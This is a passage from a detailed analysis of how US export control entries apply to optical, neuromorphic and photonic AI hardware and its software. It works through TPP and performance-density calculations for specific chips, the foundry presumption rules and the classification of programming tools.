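These devices are directly coupled in the fullest sense, but it is unclear whether they contain any logic. A filter that passes half the light followed by one that passes a third does the same as a single filter that passes a sixth. Likewise, a stack of linear plates can't do anything that one suitably complicated plate couldn't, and nothing in the stack makes a decision. Many such networks also have a fixed pattern, so it is doubtful whether they are computers. Liu and colleagues consider them best suited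 to specific image processing tasks because they are hard to reconfigure.

A diffractive network is therefore an optical computer only if a linear optical part counts as a logic element and a machine with one fixed task counts as a computer. If both do, a laboratory bench with two lenses and a camera could also need a license, because a simple lens performs a Fourier transform on the light that passes through it.

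### Which reading is better

The narrow reading fits the definition better. "Logic" is an odd word for dimming a beam, and "directly coupled" restricts little if two modulators in a row are enough. The best textual argument for a wider reading is that the same entry uses the phrase "logic gate level" in its definition of a systolic array computer. The drafters could have used "gate" for optical computers too, but they chose "computational logic elements" and may have meant something wider.

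The narrow reading also means that paragraph c controls almost nothing on the market. Officials might reject the narrow reading for that reason, although governments sometimes list a technology before anyone can sell it.

The drafters probably had in mind machines like the experimental processor that Bell Laboratories built from optical switches around 1990. Light entering a switch produced a small current inside it, and the current changed how much light the switch let out. Light also linked one switch to the next. A sensible narrow reading would surely include that machine, which suggests that the test is whether light connects the devices, even if something electrical happens inside them.

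MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* (December 2024) describes a chip that comes close to meeting this test. All the key steps of a neural network take place on the chip. For the nonlinear step, it diverts a little of the light to a photodiode, whose current changes how the remaining light passes on its way to the next layer. The chip's elements are arguably directly coupled in the same way as the Bell Laboratories switches, so a computer built around it could well be an optical computer on both readings. According to Penn Engineering, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have built another chip that carries out nonlinear functions with light.

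The hybrid machines from Lightmatter, Q.ANT and Lightelligence probably fall outside 4A004.c. An exporter who relies on this reading should keep a diagram of the signal path that marks every conversion between light and electricity. A new generation that removed the conversion between layers would need a new classification even if its speed stayed the same.

### Optical chips with a laser inside

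An optical chip that falls outside 4A004 may still meet an entry in Category 3, electronics. Paragraph 3A001.a.6 covers optical integrated circuits designed for "signal processing" that have all three of these features:

- at least one internal laser diode
- at least one internal light detector
- optical waveguides

Paragraph a.6 has no speed threshold either. Whether it covers a chip can depend on where the laser is. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a fully integrated core with a laser, two modulators and a light receiver, and this core appears to have all three features. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) put a similar kind of processor in a rack unit, but its light source is separate from the photonic chip, so the chip falls outside a.6.

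Commercial designs are moving the laser closer to the photonic chip. Lightelligence (2026) says its Tianshu card, introduced in March 2025, has a 128 × 128 optical matrix and a light source on the card. A laser on the same card is not necessarily inside the same integrated circuit, so putting it there doesn't by itself satisfy a.6. If engineers later bonded the laser to the photonic chip to save space, the chip could fall under a.6 without computing any faster.

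The chip must also be designed for signal processing. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines this as processing signals from outside the device with operations such as filtering, correlation, convolution and Fourier transforms. A chip that applies convolutions to a live radar or camera signal easily fits this definition. One that multiplies the stored weights of a language model fits it less well, although its maker may sell the same chip for both uses.

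Some older optical processors are acousto-optic devices, in which sound waves in a crystal deflect or modulate light. Paragraph 3A001.c.3 specifically covers such devices if they can process signals or images directly, for example by finding the frequencies in a radio signal, so it is the first entry for their exporter to check.

### Fast converters

Converters are often the most demanding electronics in an optical processor, and 3A001 controls them by resolution and speed. Paragraph a.5 covers converter chips, while a.14 covers chips that convert analog signals to digital ones and also store or process the results. The limits for analog-to-digital conversion are in samples per second:

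| Resolution | Converter alone (a.5) | Converter that also stores or processes data (a.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | Above 1.3 billion | Above 1.3 billion |
| 10 or 11 bits | Above 600 million | Above 1 billion |
| 12 or 13 bits | Above 400 million | Above 1 billion |
| 14 or 15 bits | Above 250 million | Above 400 million |
| 16 bits or more | Above 65 million | Above 180 million |

Hua and colleagues report that PACE's optical matrix unit can run at up to 1 GHz, so a converter that takes 1 billion samples per second is a realistic example. With 8 bits, it stays below the limit in both columns. With 10 bits, it exceeds the limit for a converter alone. If its maker puts the same 10-bit converter on a chip that also processes the data, the control applies only above 1 billion samples per second, so the chip is just outside it.

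An optical processor may have a converter for each of 128 outputs, but the exporter uses the sample rate of the fastest single channel unless the channels take turns sampling one signal, in which case their rates are added. A converter with 8 output bits counts as 8-bit even if noise leaves only six of them reliable. Lightmatter's amplifier, which gets more precision out of a given converter, could therefore also help a designer stay in a resolution range with a higher speed limit.

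For digital-to-analog converters, a.5 starts at 10 bits, so 8-bit converters are outside it at any speed. Converters with 10 or 11 bits meet the entry above 3.5 billion updates per second. Those with 12 bits or more can meet it above 1.25 billion if they also settle quickly or produce a very clean signal.

The Category 3 note that gives some chips the status of the equipment they serve also applies to a.5, a.6, a.12 and a.14. A converter made only for an uncontrolled optical processor is therefore uncontrolled too. The note does not cover a general-purpose catalog converter that the exporter ships separately, for instance as a spare part.

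### A Fourier transform in one pass

A Fourier transform finds the frequencies in a series of measurements. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, is a method that gets the result in far fewer steps than direct calculation. Paragraph 3A001.a.12 covers FFT processors that can transform N points in less than this time:

(N × log<sub>2</sub> N) / 20,480 milliseconds

For a 1,024-point FFT, log<sub>2</sub> N is 10, so the limit is (1,024 × 10) / 20,480 = 0.5 milliseconds. By the usual count, this FFT takes about 51,200 arithmetic operations, so a processor needs only about 100 million operations per second to reach the limit. Ordinary processors passed that speed long ago, but a.12 doesn't cover them because they aren't FFT processors.

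An optical Fourier engine is harder to exclude. In November 2026, Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* announced a processor that performs a discrete Fourier transform in light in a single operation. Light crosses a centimeter of chip in roughly 0.1 nanoseconds, so loading the data takes much longer than transforming it. Even a single converter loading only 10 million points per second would load 1,024 points in about 102 microseconds, well within the limit.

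Small transforms have a tighter limit, which for 16 points is (16 × 4) / 20,480 milliseconds, or about 3.1 microseconds. Moving data between a host computer and a card can take that long, so the exporter has to decide whether the "rated execution time" includes the transfer. Counting only the chip's processing time seems more natural, because a.12 covers integrated circuits and a buyer could put the chip on a faster card.

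The exporter also has two technical arguments. One is that the device doesn't use the FFT method, since interference produces the whole transform at once. This is literally correct but a weak basis for shipping without a license, because the device produces the same result and the paragraph controls devices by how quickly they produce it.

The exporter has a better argument based on the word "complex" in the paragraph. A complex transform gives both the strength and the phase of each frequency, where phase is the wave's position in its cycle. An ordinary detector measures only brightness, so it can't distinguish 1 from −1. An engine with such detectors loses the phase and arguably doesn't perform the transform in a.12. This argument fails if the engine recovers the phase with a reference beam or some other technique. The cautious course is then to treat a separately sold chip as a.12 if it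 exceeds the limit. Q.ANT plans to sell complete systems with the new processor in the second half of 2027. Because a complete server is not an integrated circuit, the exporter would classify it as a computer.

### Links that carry light but don't compute

Much of the photonic hardware in AI data centers only moves data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Lightmatter's recent products are mostly photonic interconnects, though the company also built the processor described above. One of its products, the Passage M1000, is a layer under other chips that carries up to 114 trillion bits per second by light. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed the M1000 in racks of production hardware in 2025.

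A photonic interconnect passes the first test for an optical computer, because light represents the data, but it fails the second on either reading, because it outputs the same bits it receives. An exporter can't distinguish an interconnect from a computer by its components alone. An interferometer works as a switch when it sends all its light to one output or the other, but the same interferometer can multiply by 0.25 when it is set to send 25 percent of the light to one output. The exporter has to look at what the designers built the device to do and what its control circuits allow.

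Interconnects may fall under a different entry, 4A003.g, which covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external links faster than 2.0 gigabytes per second in one direction. That equals 16 gigabits per second, which is slow for an AI data center. Even if the M1000's capacity were spread over 1,000 links and the total counted both directions, each link would carry about 7.1 gigabytes per second one way, more than three times the limit.

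Fast optical links nearly always exceed the limit, so whether paragraph g covers one usually depends on the exclusions. The paragraph doesn't cover passive equipment, the controllers that connect a computer to a network, or internal connections such as backplanes and buses. A plain fiber cable is passive, and a network card will usually count as a network controller. The clearest case for control is an optical switch specially designed to join several servers so that they can work as one machine. An exporter of a switch also has to check Category 5, which covers telecommunications.

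The M1000 is harder to classify because it connects chips inside one package and can also connect that package to others by fiber. Fibers that lead to another computer look like external connections. Paragraph g could apply if the maker designed the base layer mainly to join separate machines. If the base layer only links the chips of one processor, the exclusion for internal connections should cover it.

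Co-packaged optics put the parts that convert between electrical signals and light in the same package as a processor or switch chip. A GPU with this feature still does its arithmetic with transistors, so it remains a digital device. Its exporter should therefore test it against the AI accelerator thresholds.

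## Testing the hardware against the AI accelerator thresholds

After deciding whether a device is a neural or optical computer, an exporter checks its computing power. Entry 3A090 covers chips above set levels of computing power, and 4A090 covers computers that contain those chips. Neural and optical computers at those levels fall under 4A004.z.

Nvidia's data center GPUs exceed the AI accelerator thresholds several times over, while most neuromorphic and optical processors fall far below them. IBM's NorthPole is close enough that whether it meets them depends on its die size.

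### Two measurements

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the eCFR text is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores.

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers usually count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP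 is the highest value calculated for any of them.

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. That area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, in which the silicon channel stands up from the surface. Nearly all logic chips at 16 nanometers and below use such transistors.

The two measures together define two tiers, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for those just below. A chip on a boundary belongs in the higher tier.

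| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added the density threshold in October 2023, in an advanced computing rule separate from that month's Wassenaar update. It wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together. A small, high-density chip uses the same advanced technology as a large restricted one, so the entry covers it at a lower TPP.

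The table also shows that a chip can stay outside the thresholds by being large. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 500 square millimeters of logic to do so, and one with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 3,000. Only a package with several dies could reach 3,000, which is more than three times the area of the largest die that standard lithography equipment can print in one exposure.

### Chips that aren't for data centers

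3A090.a and b do not cover a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. This exclusion mainly benefits gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so 3A090.a still covers it, although a license exception may be available. The slightly slower RTX 4090 D has a TPP of about 4,700, so it is excluded.

The exception matters more for neuromorphic chips than for optical ones, because neuromorphic chips often go into cameras, drones and sensors, while Lightmatter and Q.ANT intend their processors for servers. Because the exception includes the word "marketed", a maker's publicity also counts as evidence. A company that designs a chip for cars will find it hard to claim the exception if it then advertises a rack of them for running language models.

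A computer built around a chip that qualifies also stays out of 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, unless it contains another chip that meets the thresholds.

### From the chip to the machine

Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip meeting the 3A090 thresholds. When a commenter objected that a single chip shouldn't bring a whole civilian product under control, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the rule so that nobody could get around 3A090 by building the chip into something else.

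4A090 covers a machine only if it is a general purpose computer. BIS doesn't classify equipment such as network security appliances, DNA sequencers, routers and switches in Category 4. Exporters are supposed to classify such equipment first as though it didn't contain the powerful chip. If that leads to an entry outside Category 4, then 4A090 doesn't apply, though another entry might.

The .z paragraphs cover machines that already belong to an older entry. The original October 2022 controls applied to "any other item" on the list that met the same performance levels, so exporters had to work out which entries were affected. The 2023 rule added .z paragraphs to nine entries, including 3A001 for chips, 4A003 for digital computers, 4A004 for neural and optical computers, and 5A002 for equipment with encryption.

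A slow neural computer can fall under 4A004.z because of a conventional part it contains. Suppose a laboratory sells a rack of learning chips and adds one H100 to train the networks before loading them onto the chips. The neuromorphic chips may be far below the thresholds, but the H100 meets them, and that can put the whole rack in 4A004.z. The exporter therefore needs a list of every processor in the machine, including the host's accelerators.

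### Four devices, with numbers

Nvidia's H100 shows how the calculation works on the hardware it was written for. Nvidia advertises up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the fastest version, but that figure depends on sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. 3A090 uses the rate for dense matrices, in which the chip performs every multiplication. That rate is half as high:

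- TPP: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- performance density: 15,832 / 814 square millimeters = 19.4

At 16 bits the H100 does half as many operations, and the TPP is practically the same. Either way the H100 is in 3A090.a.

NorthPole performs about 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of about 800 square millimeters. Its TPP is 200 × 8 = 1,600, which is at the lowest threshold, and its performance density is 1,600 / 800 = 2.0. A chip with a TPP below 2,400 needs a density of at least 3.2 to fall under 3A090.b, so NorthPole is outside that entry.

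A small change to the chip could change that. If IBM used a newer process to shrink the same design to 500 square millimeters, the density would reach 3.2 and the chip would enter 3A090.b. At 270 square millimeters, it would enter 3A090.a without being any faster. If IBM instead kept the die the same size and made the chip 50% faster, the TPP would be 2,400 and the density 3.0, which is also enough for 3A090.b. IBM could then claim the data center exception, but its published tests of NorthPole cards running a language model in a server would weaken that claim.

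Lightmatter rates its processor at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 65.5 × 16 = 1,048, about two thirds of the lowest threshold, so the exporter doesn't need to calculate a density.

The available figure for Loihi 2 is for Hala Point, a system with 1,152 of the chips, which Intel rates at up to 20 petaops, or 20,000 trillion operations per second. That is 17.4 trillion per chip, which at 8 bits gives each chip a TPP of about 139.

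| Device | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| IBM NorthPole | About 200 | 8 | About 1,600 | About 2.0 | Outside |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 | Not needed | Outside |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Up to 17.4 | 8 | Up to 139 | Not needed | Outside |

"Outside" here means only outside 3A090. Loihi 2 may still need a license as a neural computer.

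### The lower tier

A chip that 3A090 does not cover may still fall under 3A991.p, a much lighter control for chips that no stricter entry describes. A chip qualifies if it performs at least 8 trillion operations per second, counted without multiplying by the bit length, or if it can exchange data with other chips, apart from ordinary working memory, at 150 gigabytes per second or more. Entry 4A994.l covers computers and assemblies that contain such chips.

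NorthPole and Lightmatter's processor easily exceed the threshold of 8 trillion operations per second. Lightelligence's PACE barely exceeds it. Its 64 × 64 optical array performs 4,096 multiply-accumulates at once, which at 1 GHz comes to 8.2 trillion operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A slightly slower clock would put it below the threshold. Q.ANT's card performs 8 billion operations per second, a thousandth of the threshold.

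For most exporters of these devices, the choice is therefore between 4A004, which carries an NS Column 2 license requirement, and this much less restrictive tier.

### When a spike isn't a multiplication

TPP counts multiply-accumulates, but a spiking chip may never multiply. In the small example with inputs 3 and 2, the first neuron received five spikes and added a weight each time, so it performed five additions instead of two multiply-accumulates.

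Although one could argue otherwise, a chip with no multipliers seems to have a TPP above zero, because adding a weight is the same as multiplying it by 1 and adding the result, and the chip does the work of a neural network. But if each of the five additions counts as a multiply-accumulate, the chip gets a higher score than a GPU for the same sum just because it represents the number 3 as three separate spikes.

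Loihi 2 avoids the extreme version of this problem because its spikes can carry numbers, which the chip multiplies by weights. It is less clear what Intel's figure of 20 petaops for Hala Point measures. Intel obtained it with a network that kept only about one connection in ten and had only about a tenth of its neurons active at a time. Most of the 20 petaops are operations that a dense processor would have performed but Hala Point skipped.

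Intel also rates the same system at 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations per second. Counting each operation as one multiply-accumulate gives 0.33 trillion per second per chip and a TPP of 2 × 0.33 × 8, or about 5, compared with 139 using Intel's other figure.

Two rules in the notes to 3A090 lead to different scores. The exporter must assume the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, which supports a score of 139. But for chips that process both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rate counts, which supports a score closer to 5. The second rule is more specific, and it is why the H100 scores 15,832 and not twice that. It is fair to treat a neuromorphic chip the same way.

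The choice has no effect on Loihi 2 today, but it could decide the classification of a larger successor. Loihi 2 measures 31 square millimeters, and on the high figure its performance density is about 4.5. A chip of the same design with an area of 360 square millimeters, an ordinary size, would reach a TPP of 1,600 and fall under 3A090.b if its maker sold it for data centers. On the low figure, even an 800 square millimeter version would have a TPP of about 140.

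### How many bits a beam of light has

An analog signal varies continuously, so it doesn't have a bit length. An exporter who needs one for the formula could look in at least three places:

- the number format that the software uses
- the resolution of the converters that turn numbers into light
- the precision that survives the noise

For Lightmatter's processor, the first gives the 16 bits used above. If its converters passed on only 10 bits, the TPP would drop from 1,048 to 655, and if noise left only 8 usable bits, it would drop to 524.

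The definition refers to the inputs to the multiplication, so the converters are the most natural place to look for the bit length, because the light multiplies their output. The note to the controls on analog-to-digital converters also uses the nominal number of bits and ignores noise, but 3A090 has no comparable note. A manufacturer that advertises "16-bit operations" has little ground to object if an official uses that figure.

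The choice of bit length can make a far larger difference to the score. LightOn rated its free-space processor at 1,500 trillion operations per second. Its display switches each point of the beam on or off, so the input has one bit, but the scattering material that acts as the weights has no defined bit length. At 1 bit the score is 1,500, just under the lowest threshold. Counting the scattering material as 8 bits would raise the score to 12,000, not far from an H100's. LightOn's exporter did not have to settle the bit length, because 3A090 covers only integrated circuits and the processor is a box of lenses, displays and cameras.

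### The word "digital" and the text of 2022

A more basic doubt is whether 3A090 covers analog chips at all. Both tiers cover integrated circuits that have "one or more digital processing units" reaching the thresholds, but in-memory chips that add currents and photonic chips that dim light multiply in parts that aren't digital. However, a note to the entry lists neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers.

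The note's list doesn't settle whether the entry covers analog multiplication. Many neural processors and some in-memory processors are entirely digital, so the note makes sense even if analog multiplication is outside the entry. But the formula adds up the performance of "all processing units" on the chip, without the word "digital". An official could argue that one small digital controller is enough to bring a chip into the entry, and that everything on the chip then counts toward the total.

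The October 2022 text explicitly covered both digital and analog hardware, in separate paragraphs. It counted "primitive computational units", meaning small elements that take inputs, may apply weights and produce an output. Its examples included spiking units and units using photonics or nonlinear optics. For analog units, the exporter multiplied trillions of operations per second by a fixed 8, and so did not have to determine a bit length for an optical signal.

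A chip fell under that text if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. By Lightmatter's own count of operations, its processor would have scored 65.5 × 8 = 524. The 2022 notes counted each weight as an additional input, which might have doubled the score, but it would still have been far below 4,800. The old text was clearer about photonic chips but no stricter on this one.

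The October 2023 rule replaced all four of these paragraphs with the TPP formula, partly because exporters couldn't do the calculations the paragraphs required. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that "operations" had no definition and no agreed meaning in the industry, and that "bitwise operations" could cover almost any data processing. BIS considered writing a guide with its technical advisory committee, but decided that a simpler formula would be better.

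The other reason was that BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls could train AI models nearly as well as those the controls covered. Nvidia, for instance, had reduced the transfer rate of two of its data center chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The new text of 3A090 therefore has no transfer-rate test, although BIS told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping the test there. The test remains only in the lower tier, 3A991.p, at a lower level.

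BIS's replies to the comments on 3A090 don't mention analog, spiking or optical chips. An exporter can point out that BIS deleted its paragraph on analog hardware and kept the word "digital", which normally means that analog hardware is no longer covered. An official can answer that the rule was meant to widen and simplify the controls, and that nobody announced an exemption for photonics.

The wording favors the exporter's argument, at least for a chip whose multipliers are all analog. Relying on that argument to ship a photonic chip with a TPP of 5,000 would still be unwise. No photonic chip is known to be near that level, so BIS has had little reason to clarify the wording.

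### Dividing by an area of zero

Performance density is undefined for chips with planar (flat) transistors, because the formula divides by "applicable die area", which is zero for these chips. SpiNNaker2 and the first Akida chip both use planar transistors. So do most photonic chips, because their waveguides are hundreds of nanometers wide and gain little from the newest transistors.

Presumably a planar chip has no performance density and so can't meet a threshold that requires one. That would fit the purpose of the measure, which is to catch small chips made with advanced technology. This doesn't matter at a TPP of 4,800 or more, because 3A090.a then applies at any performance density.

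Hybrid packages make the gap more awkward. Suppose a processor combines 1,000 square millimeters of photonics, made with planar transistors, and a 100 square millimeter control chip made with non-planar ones. If its TPP is 1,700 with the optical multiplications counted in full, its performance density is 1,700 / 100 = 17, because the calculation leaves out the photonic area. This puts the package in 3A090.a, with a density close to that of an H100, although it covers more area and has about a ninth of the TPP.

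If the designers moved the control circuits to an older planar process, the package would have no density and would fall outside the entry. Enlarging the non-planar control chip to 540 square millimeters would also take the package outside the entry, by lowering the density to about 3.1. Neither change is related to how useful the machine is for AI.

Lightmatter's processor would reach a TPP of 1,600 if it became about 53 percent faster. It would then fall under 3A090.a if its non-planar logic took up 270 square millimeters or less, and under 3A090.b if that logic took up more than 270 but no more than 500.

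### Many small chips

The thresholds in 3A090 and 4A090 apply to each chip separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security has contrasted them with the threshold in 4A003, which is measured in weighted teraflops added up across a machine.

Intel's headline figure gives Hala Point's chips a combined TPP of 20,000 × 8 = 160,000, about as much as ten H100s. But the system is outside 4A090, because each chip's TPP is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold. The weighted teraflops limit doesn't catch it either, because that measure counts calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more, and Hala Point's neuromorphic cores don't work with numbers of that length. The only entry likely to cover the machine is the old one for neural computers.

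A server with 16 NorthPole cards has a combined TPP of about 25,600, more than one and a half times that of an H100, but no such entry covers it if a neural computer must be able to learn. The performance density threshold was meant to stop people from combining smaller chips, but it doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, and chips above that level can avoid it if their dies are large enough. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 each would roughly equal an H100. Connecting them takes time and power, which is part of why BIS could accept this lower limit, but designers build neuromorphic chips to work together in large numbers.

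BIS has since begun to add up TPP for other purposes. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule places a new restriction on a data center when it provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The total includes only chips and computers in 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, so NorthPole servers would not count.

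### What a foundry must assume

A company that designs its own chip can calculate the chip's TPP, but the foundry that manufactures it may not be able to, and a customer could lie about the figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof for foundries and for packaging companies, which enclose finished dies and connect them to other parts.

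Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers. The presumption covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors. It binds only those companies, so the chip doesn't acquire a new ECCN for anyone else, but the designer is still affected if the chip can't leave the factory without a license.

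In the August 2026 text there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **The designer's word.** A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorized", provides a datasheet or statement showing that the chip is below the 3A090.a thresholds.
- **The foundry's count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
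- **The packager's count.** A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028, which looks like a mistake. Under a literal reading, the limit would return to 30 billion for that year.

Transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP, but a foundry can determine it without knowing what the chip does. The quick method multiplies the die's area by the maximum number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. An 800-square-millimeter die made on a process that fits 35 million per square millimeter comes to 28 billion, so the chip passes. At 40 million per square millimeter, the total is 32 billion, and the foundry has to estimate the real number from the design file. NorthPole has 22 billion transistors,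 so it would pass on a proper count even if the quick method put it over the limit.

"Authorized" designers are companies that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain US allies and partners, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to supply information about their chips and customers. This status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in the definition from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer must also have applied for full approval, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies.

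### Who can still use the transistor count

The November 2026 rule barred many designers from using the two counting methods. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, the restriction applies to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, countries on three US lists of concern, including China and Russia, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can now rely only on approved or authorized status. The report says the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and splitting a design into chips that each stay below the transistor limit. BIS says more generally that the change gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

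The effect on Chinese designers was immediate. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC halted affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license. Those customers can generally still order chips at 28 and 40 nanometers if they use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. No mainland Chinese company is on BIS's list of approved designers.

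The presumption is therefore much harsher on slow, unusual chips than the thresholds are. For example, a startup in Singapore might design a spiking chip with 2 billion transistors and a TPP of 100, and order it from a foundry at 12 nanometers. Until November, the foundry could ship the chip after counting its transistors. Now the foundry must treat it as a 3A090.a data center chip unless BIS approves the startup as a designer or grants a license, even though the chip's TPP is a sixteenth of the lowest threshold. The startup could avoid this problem by using a planar 28 nanometer process, as many neuromorphic designers already do.

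Photonic chips mostly avoid the presumption as well. A chip that contains only waveguides, modulators and detectors isn't an advanced logic chip, and its coarse manufacturing process would keep it outside the presumption in any case. The electronics packaged with it may still be covered. Lightmatter's package contains 50 billion transistors, and if some of them are in non-planar logic dies, the presumption applies to those dies and the package exceeds both the 30 billion limit and the 40 billion limit planned for 2029.

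The photonic die could slightly inflate the count, because the quick method treats its whole area as if it were filled with transistors. On an older process that fits 1.5 million transistors per square millimeter, a 700 square millimeter photonic die would add about 1 billion transistors to the count, most of which don't exist. This wouldn't matter for Lightmatter, but it could put a package with 29.5 billion real transistors over the limit until someone checked the design file.

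Lightmatter would have to rely on its standing as a designer. As an American company it should be able to qualify, and a datasheet showing a TPP of 1,048 would then be enough to overcome the presumption. If a company with a Chinese parent submitted the same package and datasheet, the foundry would still need a license to ship the package.

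## Classifying design software, programming tools and technical know-how

An exporter who has classified a machine still has to classify the software and know-how that go with it, which have their own numbers in groups D and E. A programming kit does not take the number 4A004 just because it runs on a neural computer. Whether it belongs in 4D001, the software entry that corresponds to 4A004, depends on what the software is for.

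### Development, production and use

In the eCFR text, paragraph 4D001.a covers software "specially designed" or modified for the "development" or "production" of equipment in 4A004 and several other entries. It doesn't mention "use". The EAR define all three words:

- **Development** is every stage before serial production. The examples that BIS gives include design research, prototypes, pilot production schemes and layouts.
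- **Production** is every stage of making the product, from product engineering and manufacture to assembly, testing and quality assurance.
- **Use** is operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

Software that lays out a learning circuit is used for development, and software that tests finished chips at the factory is used for production. Both can fall under 4D001. A kit for writing programs that run on the chip is used for neither, because its user is operating a machine that already exists.

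A customer who writes a program is developing an application, while 4D001.a concerns the development of the computer. The absence of "use" from 4D001 also looks deliberate, because 4D980, which covers software for fingerprint computers, lists "development", "production" and "use".

The same three words produce different results for other hardware:

| Hardware | Software to design or make it | Software to program or run it | Know-how |
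|---|---|---|---|
| Neural or optical computer (4A004) | 4D001 | No matching entry | 4E001, including "use" |
| Computer with powerful AI chips (4A090) | 4D090 | No matching entry | 4E001, excluding "use" |
| Powerful AI chip (3A090) | 3D001 | No matching entry | 3E001, excluding "use" |
| Computer in the lower tier (4A994) | 4D994 | 4D994 | 4E992 |
| Chip in the lower tier (3A991) | 3D991 | 3D991 | 3E991 |

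Software with no matching entry is usually EAR99, although encryption can bring it under Category 5. An exporter can't infer a program's classification from how strictly the EAR control the machine it operates. In the table, software for running a lightly controlled AI server has its own entry, 4D994, but software for running a strictly controlled neural computer has none. The practical difference is small because 4D994 carries only anti-terrorism controls.

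Know-how is different because 4E001.a covers technology for the "use" of a neural or optical computer. However, BIS treats information as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities in the definition. An ordinary operating manual covers one or two of them, so it normally falls outside 4E001. A complete service manual that extends to overhaul and refurbishing could fall within it.

Second, the entry covers only technology "required" for the controlled item, meaning the part that is peculiarly responsible for its controlled performance, characteristics or functions. For a fast digital computer, that is the information needed to exceed the performance threshold. 4A004.b has no threshold, so for a neural computer it is the information on how the hardware changes its connections, and would not include a description of the power supply.

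### Programming frameworks

Lava is a framework that Intel released in 2021 for writing spiking network programs. A developer describes groups of neurons and the connections between them, and Lava can run the resulting network on an ordinary processor. To run it on a Loihi chip, the developer needs a separate extension, which Intel has shared only with members of its research community.

Intel put the source code for the public part of Lava on the internet for anyone to copy, and published software is generally outside the EAR. Even if Intel had kept the code private, it would not belong in 4D001, because it is not used to design or make Loihi chips.

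The extension is not public, so it is subject to the EAR. Intel made it specifically for Loihi 2, which is very likely a neural computer, but 4D001.a does not cover the extension because its purpose is to run programs on the chip. 4D994 does not cover it either, because that entry includes operating software only for machines in 4A994 and 4A101 (missile-related computers). The extension is therefore probably EAR99. If Loihi 2 is not a neural computer, the extension would probably fall under 3D991 or 4D994 instead, since the chip exceeds the lower tier's threshold.

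SpiNNaker2 is a harder case because software on the chip's own cores does the learning. The legal definition of a neural computer depends on what the hardware can do, so an official would have a weak argument that this software serves "production" by turning the machine into a neural computer. If programmable cores count as a hardware capability to learn, the machine was already a neural computer before installation, and if they don't, installing the software doesn't make it one.

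A kit may also come with trained networks. The August 2026 list had an entry for the weights of large AI models, 4E091, but it covered only models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By the entry's method, training takes about 6 operations per weight for each piece of training data. A model with 3 billion weights, like the one IBM ran on NorthPole, would need 6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train on 10 trillion pieces of text, which is less than a five-hundredth of the threshold.

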